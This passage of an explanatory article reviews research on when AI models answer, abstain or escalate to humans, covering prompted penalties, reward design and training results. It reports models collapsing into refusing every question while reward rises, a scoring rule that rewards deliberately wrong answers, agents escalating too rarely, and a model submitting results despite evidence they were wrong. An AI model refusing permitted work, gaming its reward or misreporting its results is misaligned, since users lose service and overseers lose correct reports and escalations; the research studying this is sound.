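GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the time at the three penalties. Changing the instructions made much more difference. When Kim and Jung told GPT-5-mini only to maximise its expected score, it chose a wrong option 23.5% of the time. The rate was 21.5% when they told it to abstain if unsure, and 12.8% when they told it to abstain if none of the choices was correct. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the same three instructions gave rates of 31.2%, 32.5% and 9.1%.

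These results are stronger evidence about wording than about stakes. With 4 points for a right answer, a model should guess if its chance of being right is above 11% at the smallest penalty, or above 33% at the largest, so changing the penalty should affect only questions where that chance falls between the two figures. A model that has solved the problem and finds its answer missing from the options should abstain at every penalty. The most effective instruction also included a useful hint that there might be no right option.

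### Why the same model can do well in one test and badly in another

Two of these experiments tested GPT-5-mini, with very different results. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's test, 87.1% of its decisions were right when it was given the costs and more time to reason. On the hardest questions in Wang and colleagues' test, only 25.6% of its decisions at high penalties matched the best choice given its stated confidence. The tasks and scoring differed, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also made the decision easier by supplying an accuracy figure and asking about escalation in a separate turn, after the model had made its prediction.

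Models seem to respond better to stated stakes when the decision whether to answer is separated from the task itself. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), models could answer multiple-choice questions or refuse, under scoring rules that ranged from 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one to 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. According to Moon, frontier models in the study refused more often as the penalty grew, but not as often as they should have. They chose better when they had only the decision to make, or when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

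Moon showed small models their own answers, stated the chance that each was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models still mostly ignored the threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 versions averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when Moon posed the same choice without any question attached. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46 with the question attached, but when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

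Moon also fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. A version trained at four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same sentence also made it answer almost everything. Qwen3.5-9B learned a more reliable rule in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuning, probably because it could read the accuracy in the prompt and write out the calculation before deciding.

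Much of this supports Kolt's point about competence. The models often fail to estimate their chances or to apply a stated cost to an estimate, and they do better when someone supplies the missing step. A company that writes its review cost into an agent's instructions should therefore check that the agent uses the figure, for example by running the same claims with different figures and seeing which decisions change. A higher escalation rate after the company adds the figure doesn't show that the agent uses it, since new wording alone can change the rate.

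### The missing test of an escalation charge

No published experiment appears to vary the stated cost of escalating to a human while keeping the stated cost of an error fixed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave their prompted models one ratio and no separate cost for escalation. Moon and Zong and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining, but no human took over the question when a model abstained. Shaikh includes a cost for each handover in the formula for the threshold, but this does not test whether a model would respond to a cost stated in its prompt.

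Such a test is useful because models that react more to wording than to amounts may respond differently to doubling the price of escalation than to halving the price of an error, even though the two changes should in theory have the same effect. A prompt that repeatedly mentions the cost of the supervisor's time could suppress escalation at any price, just as a line that mentions abstaining can produce abstention at any threshold.

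The shop could run the test on its own claims. The prompt would state an error cost of $100 and a review cost of $1, $5 or $20, for which the best confidence thresholds are 99%, 95% and 80%. The shop would also need a version of the prompt that mentions the review cost without giving an amount. If the agent escalated equally often at all three review costs but less often than with no mention of cost, the mention itself would be reducing escalation. If, as the review cost rose, the agent first stopped escalating the claims it was most sure about, it would be using the number roughly as intended.

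Even this test would show only whether a model uses a charge stated in its prompt, not how training under a charge would change its behavior. A model that ignores stated charges may still learn to stop escalating if every escalation lowers its reward, and a model that handles them well before training may lose that ability under a badly chosen reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports an example involving abstention: frontier models were "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty for errors was only in the prompt, but models trained with different penalties learned to take different levels of risk.

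## Training models to answer or abstain under different rewards

Several research groups have trained language models to answer or abstain under different rewards. Their experiments show that models can learn from rewards when to abstain, but also that training can produce a model that never answers.

### Why right-or-wrong grading teaches guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam scored only on accuracy. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a score, whatever the model's estimate of its chance of being right.

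One review of ten widely used tests found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. Training on similar rewards also seems to discourage abstention. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that further training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining, averaged over two pairs of models.

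Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and "I don't know" earns 0. By the earlier formula for rewards that give points for success, answering then beats abstaining when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 therefore set the threshold at 50%, 75% and 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Moon's scoring rule is the same rule with the points shifted and rescaled.

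Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty for wrong answers because a cautious model does best under a high penalty and a bold one does best under a low penalty. Without a stated penalty, no single model can be best in both cases unless it is always right. They also want the established tests changed, since developers could ignore a few extra tests of honesty. Their argument concerns which answers would maximise a model's score, and does not show that training with such a score produces a model that gives those answers.

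### Rewards with three values

Many of the training experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same question, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) used GRPO to compare two rewards. The first gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the group of responses sampled for a question contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all score −1, so training doesn't favor abstaining over answering wrongly. The second gives 0 for abstaining, so abstentions in that group score above average and become more likely.

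Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The thresholds follow from the rewards.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, the same as for an error | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
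| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

A penalty for abstaining that was half the error penalty reduced abstention from 24.0% to 15.4%. A penalty equal to the error penalty almost eliminated it, as the theory predicts, because abstaining is then never better than guessing. These models responded to the size of the penalty, unlike most of the models that read about stakes in a prompt.

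The model trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining also chose well when to abstain. On difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards answered nearly all of them incorrectly. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their main measure also gives abstentions 0 points. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2.

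With a reward of 0 for abstaining, the threshold is 50% for every question. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider this too rigid and vary the reward with difficulty. If the model gets a question right in a share p of its attempts, abstaining earns 1 − 2p, which ranges from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is still better exactly when p is below 50%, but the incentive is stronger on both sides of that threshold.

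When Pan and colleagues put this reward directly into GRPO, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points. On a hard question, a high reward for abstaining raises the group's average, so a rare right answer exceeds that average by less. They therefore compared responses using the ordinary rewards, then added 1 − 2p to the result for abstentions. This version did better than the ordinary three-valued reward on 17 of 31 abstention datasets. That is weak evidence of an improvement, because each version was trained only once.

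*Honesty over Accuracy* reports experiments that varied the penalty for errors, first in prompts and then in training. In the prompting study, 11 frontier models answered questions on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with a stated penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty hardly changed either figure.

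The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error.

| Penalty λ | Result of training |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost never abstains, about 15% wrong |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Abstains on 5–10% of easier puzzles and 60–95% of harder ones, under 2% wrong |
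| 10 | Abstains on about 10% of easier puzzles and over 95% of harder ones, under 1% wrong |
| 20 | Abstains on every puzzle |

When scored with a penalty of 20, the model trained at a penalty of 10 earned 0.56 points per puzzle, while a model that always abstains earns nothing, so caution alone doesn't explain the behavior of the model trained at 20. Training at 10 nearly failed too. After 80 steps, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles, and this rate didn't fall back to 10% until step 300.

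For a larger model on competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost zero to 34%. Another model was trained on a mixture of penalties, with the current one stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 across the models trained separately under one penalty each. Training under a fixed penalty set the abstention threshold more reliably than training a model to follow the penalty stated in the prompt.

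### Filtering answers instead

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and decide afterwards which of its answers to release. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-14B and 2,000 trivia questions.

The simpler filter prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is true, converts the response into a probability using 500 graded examples, and releases the answer if the probability exceeds a requested threshold. For the learned selector, the researchers first trained an add-on to the model on 8,000 graded answers to predict which answers were right. At a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t, an error loses t and abstaining earns 0. The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%.

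| Method | Questions answered | Share of answers wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

The selector answered more questions than the simple filter and made fewer errors. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair because the reinforcement-learning models trained on 504 questions and the selector on 2,000. Results also varied between training runs, so Terven and colleagues do not conclude that reinforcement learning cannot teach abstention. On a second set of questions, the selector's average score was −0.012, slightly worse than never answering. Its estimates were less useful on questions unlike those it had learned from.

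### How a model can learn to refuse everything

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a sensible penalty can produce a model that refuses everything. Suppose an error loses 3 points, so the confidence threshold for answering is 75%. Half of the questions are easy, and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The other half are hard, and its chance is 20%. Answering earns an average of 0.6 points on an easy question and loses 2.2 on a hard one. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.3 points per question, compared with −0.8 for answering everything and 0 for refusing everything.

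Training adjusts a model's policy in many small steps. Because the same parameters affect easy and hard questions, an adjustment that makes the model answer fewer hard questions can also make it answer fewer easy ones. If the model starts by answering nearly everything, the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones, and it becomes less likely to answer either kind.

Two forces might be expected to stop this fall. The easy questions still earn points when the model answers them. Developers also usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, known as a KL penalty, and the original model answered nearly everything. Che and colleagues show that both forces fade together. Let P be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v be the same tendency expressed as log-odds, with v₀ its value in the original model. The push on v is

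P(1 − P) × [expected score from answering − β(v − v₀)],

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor P(1 − P) multiplies both the reward and the pull back toward the original model. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.00002 when it answers once in 50,000 attempts. By then, neither force can move the model much in any reasonable time.

During the collapse, the model stops answering and its average reward rises from −0.8 toward 0, so a developer who watches only the reward will see steady improvement.

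To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on a mix of factual questions that it usually got right and ones that it usually got wrong. The model had to begin each response with a word that meant either answering or refusing, so they could read P directly. On 500 separate questions of the easier kind, the median P fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. The model still got 94–97% of these questions right when it was forced to answer, so it had not lost the knowledge.

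When the reward signal was removed from only the hard questions in a control experiment, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. By the end of the main experiment, the reward's measured effect on the training updates was zero, and the KL penalty's effect was almost zero.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, although it initially answered only about half of the questions it could answer. P then stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the model began answering again. The median returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65 because the model still refused many questions it could have answered. The theory allows for this escape but predicts that it can take extremely long, and the smaller model had not escaped by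 step 8,000.

GRPO can cause a further problem because it usually divides each response's distance from the group's average score by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a model that now abstains almost every time writes eight responses, of which seven abstain and one is a wrong answer. If abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, the wrong answer's value after the division is −2.65. If a wrong answer scores −9 instead, the standard deviation is nine times larger, so the value is still −2.65. A single right answer among seven abstentions would get +2.65.

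The algorithm therefore treats errors in such groups as though the penalty were 1, whatever the designer chose, which moves the threshold to 50%. With a penalty of 9, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure, but these groups push it to answer when it is 60% sure. Leaving out the division keeps the designed penalty but does not prevent the collapse, which occurred in the experiments above even without the division. Discarding groups in which every response has the same score does not help either, because it only uses more responses per training step.

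### When the collapse happens

The collapse requires three conditions, at least in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse. Answering everything must lose points on average, abstaining must be an action the model chooses during training, and the questions must share a limited internal signal that governs whether the model answers. If each question had its own parameter, the model would learn nearly the right threshold.

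The first condition may be common. Ravikumar cites a knowledge test by Jackson and colleagues with an error penalty of 1, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero. The condition also fits the puzzle experiment in *Honesty over Accuracy*. The model trained without a penalty got about 84% of the puzzles right, so answering everything would lose points at penalties of 10 and 20, which require 91% and 95% accuracy to break even. Abstention surged only at these two penalties. The researchers did not measure whether the training signals had faded, so the match is only suggestive.

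Wei and colleagues, by contrast, trained models to abstain without collapse. Che and colleagues give two reasons why this does not contradict their theory. The error penalty in those experiments was 1, so the division in GRPO could not distort it. The models also had retrieved documents, so they may have been right often enough to gain points by answering every question.

The published figures only partly support the second reason. With documents, Llama 3.1 got 60% of the CRAG questions right when it answered nearly everything. Without documents, it got only 43% right, so answering everything would lose points. The model trained with the three-valued reward still answered 55% of the questions. If its training questions were about as hard as the test questions, an average loss from answering everything is not enough to cause a collapse.

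Che and colleagues built their training mixture to meet the first condition, used one family of models, and required each model to commit to answering or abstaining in its first word. They did not test models that can reason at length before saying "I don't know", as many systems allow. Their results show that the collapse can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

### Training a confidence report

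Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training so that the model cannot stop answering and its answers always provide something to learn from. The model must answer every question and report a probability that its answer is right. The developer applies a threshold to that probability only when the model is in use.

To encourage honesty, the reward for a reported probability should be a proper scoring rule, under which reporting the true probability earns the highest expected score. One such rule deducts the Brier score, the squared-error measure described earlier. If the true probability is 70%, reporting 70% loses 0.21 on average, while reporting 100% loses 0.30 and reporting 50% loses 0.25.

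A proper scoring rule alone can favor a model that deliberately answers wrongly. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence loses 0.21 points on average, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0% loses nothing. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for right answers and show that it must be more than 1 point. With a reward of 2 points, the first model gains 0.60 and loses 0.21 on average, for a net score of 0.39, while the second still scores 0.

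With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered about 80% of questions after the threshold was applied, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% on the share of questions answered and 94% on accuracy. If errors become more harmful, a developer can change the threshold without retraining the model, because the same reports still apply.

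The method depends on reported confidence tracking correctness. Che and colleagues cite *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran and colleagues, 2026). If the claim in that title holds generally, a model may report 95% confidence in a wrong answer because it has settled on that answer, and any threshold below 95% would miss the error.

Training against real outcomes should reduce this problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a numerical confidence after reasoning, using a reward for correctness plus the Brier score. They report better accuracy and calibration. Che and colleagues used a simple formula to read confidence from the model's internal state and did not test written reports, so their success does not show that a model's own statements would be as reliable.

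*Honesty over Accuracy* compares models trained to abstain with a model trained to report its confidence, using a method similar to Damani and colleagues', on mathematics questions. The confidence-reporting model did as well as the abstaining models when errors carried no penalty, but the abstaining models scored higher whenever errors were penalized. Training a model to report its confidence avoids one way training can fail, but it does not necessarily produce better decisions than successful abstention training.

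### What could happen with escalation

The same mathematics suggests that penalizing escalation could make an agent stop escalating altogether. This is an inference from the results on abstention; these experiments did not measure it.

Suppose an agent is charged 1 for escalating and 4 for an error, and both charges equal the real costs. It is 99% sure of its answer in 80% of cases and 60% sure in the rest. It should escalate the uncertain cases, which saves 0.6 per case on average, and handle the confident ones alone, which saves 0.96. Because the confident cases are four times as common, the total incentive to act alone is about six times the total incentive to escalate. If both kinds of case share the same internal signal, training could reduce escalation on the uncertain cases too. The agent would then escalate too little even though the charges are correct, which the threshold formula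 does not predict.

Once escalation is rare, the factor P(1 − P) is small again, because it is zero when P is either 0 or 1. If the agent escalates a kind of case 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include an escalation. The other groups provide no information about the reward for escalating. Terven and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for abstention. When every response in a group is an answer, the penalty for answering is the same for all and cancels out when the responses are compared.

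Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores could give even a tiny penalty for escalating a large effect. Suppose a model attempts an easy case eight times. It acts alone correctly in seven attempts, with no penalty, and escalates in the eighth. After the division, the escalation's value is −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.01 or 1.

A developer would also find this collapse harder to notice. A model that refuses every question is plainly useless, but an agent that never escalates still closes cases. Because some of its attempts succeed and others fail, training can keep improving its accuracy while its escalation rate stays at zero.

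Some evidence suggests that models can still learn to abstain or ask when they are penalized for it. Llama 3.1 abstained on about 8% of the CRAG questions before training and on 15% after training with a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining. In Overman and Bayati's office and household tasks, agents learned to ask at nearly every risky step even though asking carried a penalty.

Abstention is also a simpler choice than escalation, because it earns a fixed reward regardless of how well a reviewer would do. Ravikumar distinguishes abstaining for lack of confidence from refusing because a policy forbids the response. An agent that must escalate a large refund is closer to the second case, since it may be certain of the right decision but lack the authority to make it.

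A model that has learned to abstain has learned only part of what escalation requires, because it has not practiced deciding what to ask or using the reply. To learn those skills, it needs training in which someone answers its questions and each question reduces its reward.

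## Training agents to ask for help when each question has a price

Since 2025, several groups have trained agents with a simulated human, usually a language model, that answers their questions. In most of this work, the agent asks the user who set the task, which is clarification rather than escalation, but the trade-off is the same.

### Tasks that cannot be done without asking

HiL-Bench, the test by Trinh and colleagues, has 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks. Human annotators left three to five gaps in each task. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that sets no time limit. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

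The agent can ask about a gap at any time. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares the question with a list of gaps. It returns the missing information if the question targets one of them and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Each question can resolve only one gap, so the agent cannot ask for everything at once. The researchers kept a task only if reference models almost always failed it without asking and at least one model usually solved it when given all the information.

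The score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of gaps the model asks about and the share of its questions that are on target. In the table, a model succeeds on a task if at least one of its three attempts passes.

| Model | Success with all information | Success when it must ask | Gaps asked about | Questions on target | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
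| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

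The paper's text gives slightly different figures, with a best result of 38% on database tasks and 12% on coding tasks when the model must ask.

The models asked for help too rarely. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per database task, although these tasks have four gaps on average. But the better models ask more often than the fall in success suggests, because missing a single gap fails the task. A model with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four in 14% of attempts. With three attempts, it would succeed on about 36% of tasks, close to Claude's 39%.

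Even when Claude could ask questions, it sometimes submitted a result despite explicit evidence that the result was wrong. It did this in 8 of the 20 failed database attempts that a language model had classified as pursuing the wrong goal or making up information.

A longer leaderboard in the paper includes newer models. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 32% of coding tasks, up from 1% for GPT-5.4, and on 27% of database tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 15% of coding tasks and 39% of database tasks. Results can evidently change quickly from one model to the next, but even GPT-5.5 asked about only 53% of the gaps.

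Ask-F1 does not rank models by how often they finish the job. On coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the first four models and the highest success rate. It asked 4.7 questions per task, most of them off target, while GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two. Which of them a company should prefer depends on what a wasted question costs, and Ask-F1 builds in its own answer. If no two questions target the same gap, the score equals

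2 × gaps found / (questions asked + gaps in the task).

Another question therefore raises the expected score when its chance of finding a new gap is more than half the current score. That chance must be above 10% for an agent scoring 0.2 and above 40% for one scoring 0.8. The implicit penalty for asking rises with the agent's score, although a human's time costs the same throughout.

### Rewarding questions that find a gap

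Ask-F1 gives an agent little to learn from because it provides only one score, at the end of a task. Trinh and colleagues therefore trained a model with a reward for each question. The model receives +0.3 for a question that targets a gap and −0.1 for one that is irrelevant or repeats a question that has already resolved a gap. At the end, it also receives a reward equal to the share of gaps it asked about.

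In effect, each question carries a penalty of 0.1, and finding a gap earns 0.4. With these rewards alone, asking raises the agent's expected reward when the chance of finding a gap exceeds 0.1/0.4, or 25%. In a task with four gaps, the final bonus adds 0.25 for each new gap found, which lowers the threshold to about 15%.

A model that never asks scores zero. If fewer than 15% of a model's early questions find a gap, it would score higher by not asking, and training could push it towards never asking. The researchers tried to prevent this by withholding the final bonus from a model that finds no gaps, but the rule has no effect because that model's share of the bonus is already zero. The credit for finding gaps does protect against this, but only if the model finds them often enough at the start.

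The reward includes nothing for completing the task and no penalty for errors, so the model gets the same reward whether or not it uses the answers. Coverage of the gaps is a reasonable substitute for task success on HiL-Bench, where no task can succeed until the agent has resolved every gap. It would work poorly in the refund shop, where many claims need no question and the agent can still decide them wrongly.

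The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 tasks of one kind, either database or coding, and tested it on 30 new ones. For both kinds, the trained model asked about more gaps, wasted a smaller share of its questions and completed more tasks. Training on either kind also improved performance on the other, though by less. The paper shows the size of these gains only in a chart. With 30 test tasks, one extra success adds 3.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

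Trinh and colleagues consider the transfer between domains their strongest evidence that the model learned a general ability to recognise what it cannot resolve alone. However, both domains use the same question tool, and every task has several gaps. The model could have learned to expect gaps in such tasks and look for them. Testing it on tasks with no gaps would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

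### A free allowance of questions

A designer can also let the agent ask some questions without penalty and penalize only the rest. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a simulated household robot. When a user asks for a cup and the home contains several, the robot can ask yes-or-no questions about the cup's appearance, size or location.

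The robot earns 10 points for success, 2.5 for each intermediate goal and up to 1 point in total for useful questions. It loses 0.01 at every step and 0.05 for each question beyond its allowance. By default, the allowance is the smallest number of questions that can identify the object.

Leaving aside the intermediate goals, an extra question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. That threshold is low, and the robot asked many questions. In homes it had not seen before, it asked 2.6 times the minimum number on average and succeeded 89.8% of the time.

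The extra questions were spread unevenly across runs. The paper's efficiency measure gives a successful run a score of 1 if the robot asked exactly the minimum number of questions, all relevant, and at most 0.5 otherwise. The average over all runs was 0.632, so the robot must have asked exactly the minimum in at least 41% of the successful runs.

Ramrakhya and colleagues then trained separate robots with allowances of zero, one, two or four questions above the minimum. Robots with larger allowances succeeded more often and asked more questions. The paper plots the rates for each allowance but doesn't list them. This fits the concern that penalizing questions suppresses useful ones, but the effect is puzzling because the penalty is so small. Four extra free questions spare the robot a penalty of at most 0.2 points, while success earns 10. Either the penalty affected training more than the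 threshold formula predicts, or chance differences between training runs contributed.

Removing the credit for useful questions lowered the success rate far more than any charge for asking did. When the robot earned points only for intermediate goals, it asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions but succeeded in 34.9% of runs, compared with 37.3% for a program that picked an object of the right kind at random and then moved it perfectly. When the robot was rewarded only for final success, with a small penalty for each step, it asked nothing and never succeeded.

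The researchers also trained a robot to imitate successful examples. On new tasks, some of which needed more questions than the training tasks, it asked 0.8 times the minimum number of questions and succeeded in 34.1% of runs. The robot trained with reinforcement learning asked 2.5 times the minimum and succeeded in 65.2%, so for this robot, asking too many questions was a much less serious mistake than asking too few.

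### Scoring the decision to ask

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated household robot that helps people over several days. Each hour, the robot infers what a person is doing and what help they need, then decides whether to check with them before acting. Its reward depends on c, the penalty for asking a question, and on whether the question was needed, meaning that the robot would have been wrong without asking.

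| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot asks** | 1 − c | −c |
| **Robot acts** | −1 | 1 |

If the chance that a question is needed is n, asking earns n − c on average and acting earns 1 − 2n. Asking is therefore better when

n > (1 + c)/3.

Even when questions carry no penalty, the robot should ask only if its chance of being wrong is more than one in three. The shop's agent should escalate when its chance of being wrong reaches one in twenty. To produce that threshold with this reward, the designer would have to give the robot 0.85 points for every question.

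Here too, a needless question carries a hidden penalty, because the robot loses the point it would have earned by acting correctly. If the robot instead earned 1 − c whenever it asked, the threshold would be c/2, and setting c to 0.1 would suit the shop.

He and colleagues also tested a version based on learning to defer, in which the designer sets the costs of a question and an error directly. Its training loss favours asking when the chance of an error exceeds the ratio of the question's cost to the error's, which is 5% for the shop. They then apply the same ratio to the trained model's output, so the robot asks whenever the model gives asking a probability above it. With the shop's costs, the robot would ask even if that probability were only 10%. If training leaves the model unsure whether to ask in many cases, this rule makes the robot ask too often.

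In the experiments, both versions often asked many questions at first and fewer as they gained experience, which is what a penalty for each question is meant to encourage. A prompted robot with two worked examples asked most often. Some prompted versions that reasoned in several steps before deciding tended to ask too few questions. There was also a daily limit on questions, so the reward was not the only thing limiting how often the trained robots asked.

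He and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. An extra question improves this score only if it raises the chance of success by more than the current score. If a robot scores 0.6, the question must raise its chance of success by more than 60 percentage points. That threshold suits a home where an error is less than twice as bad as a question, but in the shop it would reward the robot for asking far too rarely.

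### Crediting what the answer adds

An agent may need to ask a question but ask a useless one, such as a bare request for more context. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) address this problem in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* with a reward called CIGAsk. Their training material included questions about financial tables. A typical ambiguous question asks for an amount without naming the year, when the table lists two years.

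CIGAsk adds two terms to the score for the final answer. The first measures how much the user's reply helps. A fixed copy of the original model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply. The agent earns 0.3 times the change in the logarithm of that probability, limited to between −0.15 and 0.6 per question.

The second term depends on whether the dataset labels the original request as ambiguous. If it does, the agent gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the request is clear, the agent loses 0.3 for asking and gets no bonus for answering directly. Taken alone, this term favours asking when the chance of ambiguity exceeds one in three, as PACT's reward does when questions are free.

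The researchers removed each term in turn from the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The answer score measures overlap with the correct answer and has a maximum of 1.

| Reward | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the ambiguity term | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without the information term | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
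| Answer score only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The last row is the most relevant to what causes under-escalation. Its reward did not penalise ordinary questions, and the replies could improve the answer, yet the model asked about only 8.7% of ambiguous requests, up from none before reinforcement learning. Removing an escalation penalty would therefore not have fixed this model. As with abstention, training can rarely reward a behaviour that a model hardly ever tries.

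Judged by the dataset's labels, the model with both terms asked for help too often. If 16% of requests are ambiguous, as in the dataset overall, then in every 1,000 requests it would ask for help with about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. Without the ambiguity term, it would ask for help with about 27 ambiguous requests and 30 clear ones.

For every 1,000 requests, the ambiguity term therefore makes the model ask a question in about 300 more of them and raises the total answer score by 59 points. If the burden on the user in each of those extra requests outweighs about a fifth of the value of a fully correct answer, the model that asks less is the better choice. Li and colleagues do not account for this burden when they call CIGAsk's result the best on this dataset. Each figure comes from a single training run.

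A simpler reward had already produced better-targeted requests on school mathematics. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, removed one key quantity from each of 1,368 test problems. During training on similar problems, a model earned 1 point for a right answer and 0.5 for asking for missing information, and lost 0.5 for asking when nothing was missing.

Before training, Qwen3-1.7B asked questions on 1.8% of the incomplete problems when it did not reason at length first. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.6%, and the trained model also asked questions on 7.7% of the complete problems. Its accuracy on the original problems rose from 78.0% to 82.0%.

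The reward gives a model half a point for any request, however vague. On problems with an added misleading detail, the trained model asked 88.2% of the time but answered only 37.1% correctly after the reply. Some of these errors may come from faulty reasoning rather than bad questions. Still, the model earns the half point even when its question does not help, which CIGAsk's information term is designed to avoid.

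### Knowing which questions were needed

All of these rewards use information about each training task that an agent at work would lack.

| Reward | Charge | Credit for asking | What the designer must know | Asking after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | 0.1 if off target | 0.3 if on target, plus share of gaps found | Every gap in the task | More gaps found, fewer wasted questions |
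| Ramrakhya and colleagues | 0.05 beyond the allowance | Up to 1 for useful questions | The minimum number of questions and which ones help | Too much: 2.6 times the minimum |
| He and colleagues | c for every question | 1 if needed | Whether acting alone would have been wrong | Often at first, then less |
| Li and colleagues | 0.3 if the request is clear | 0.3 if ambiguous, plus information gained | Ambiguity labels and correct answers | Too much: 26% of clear requests |
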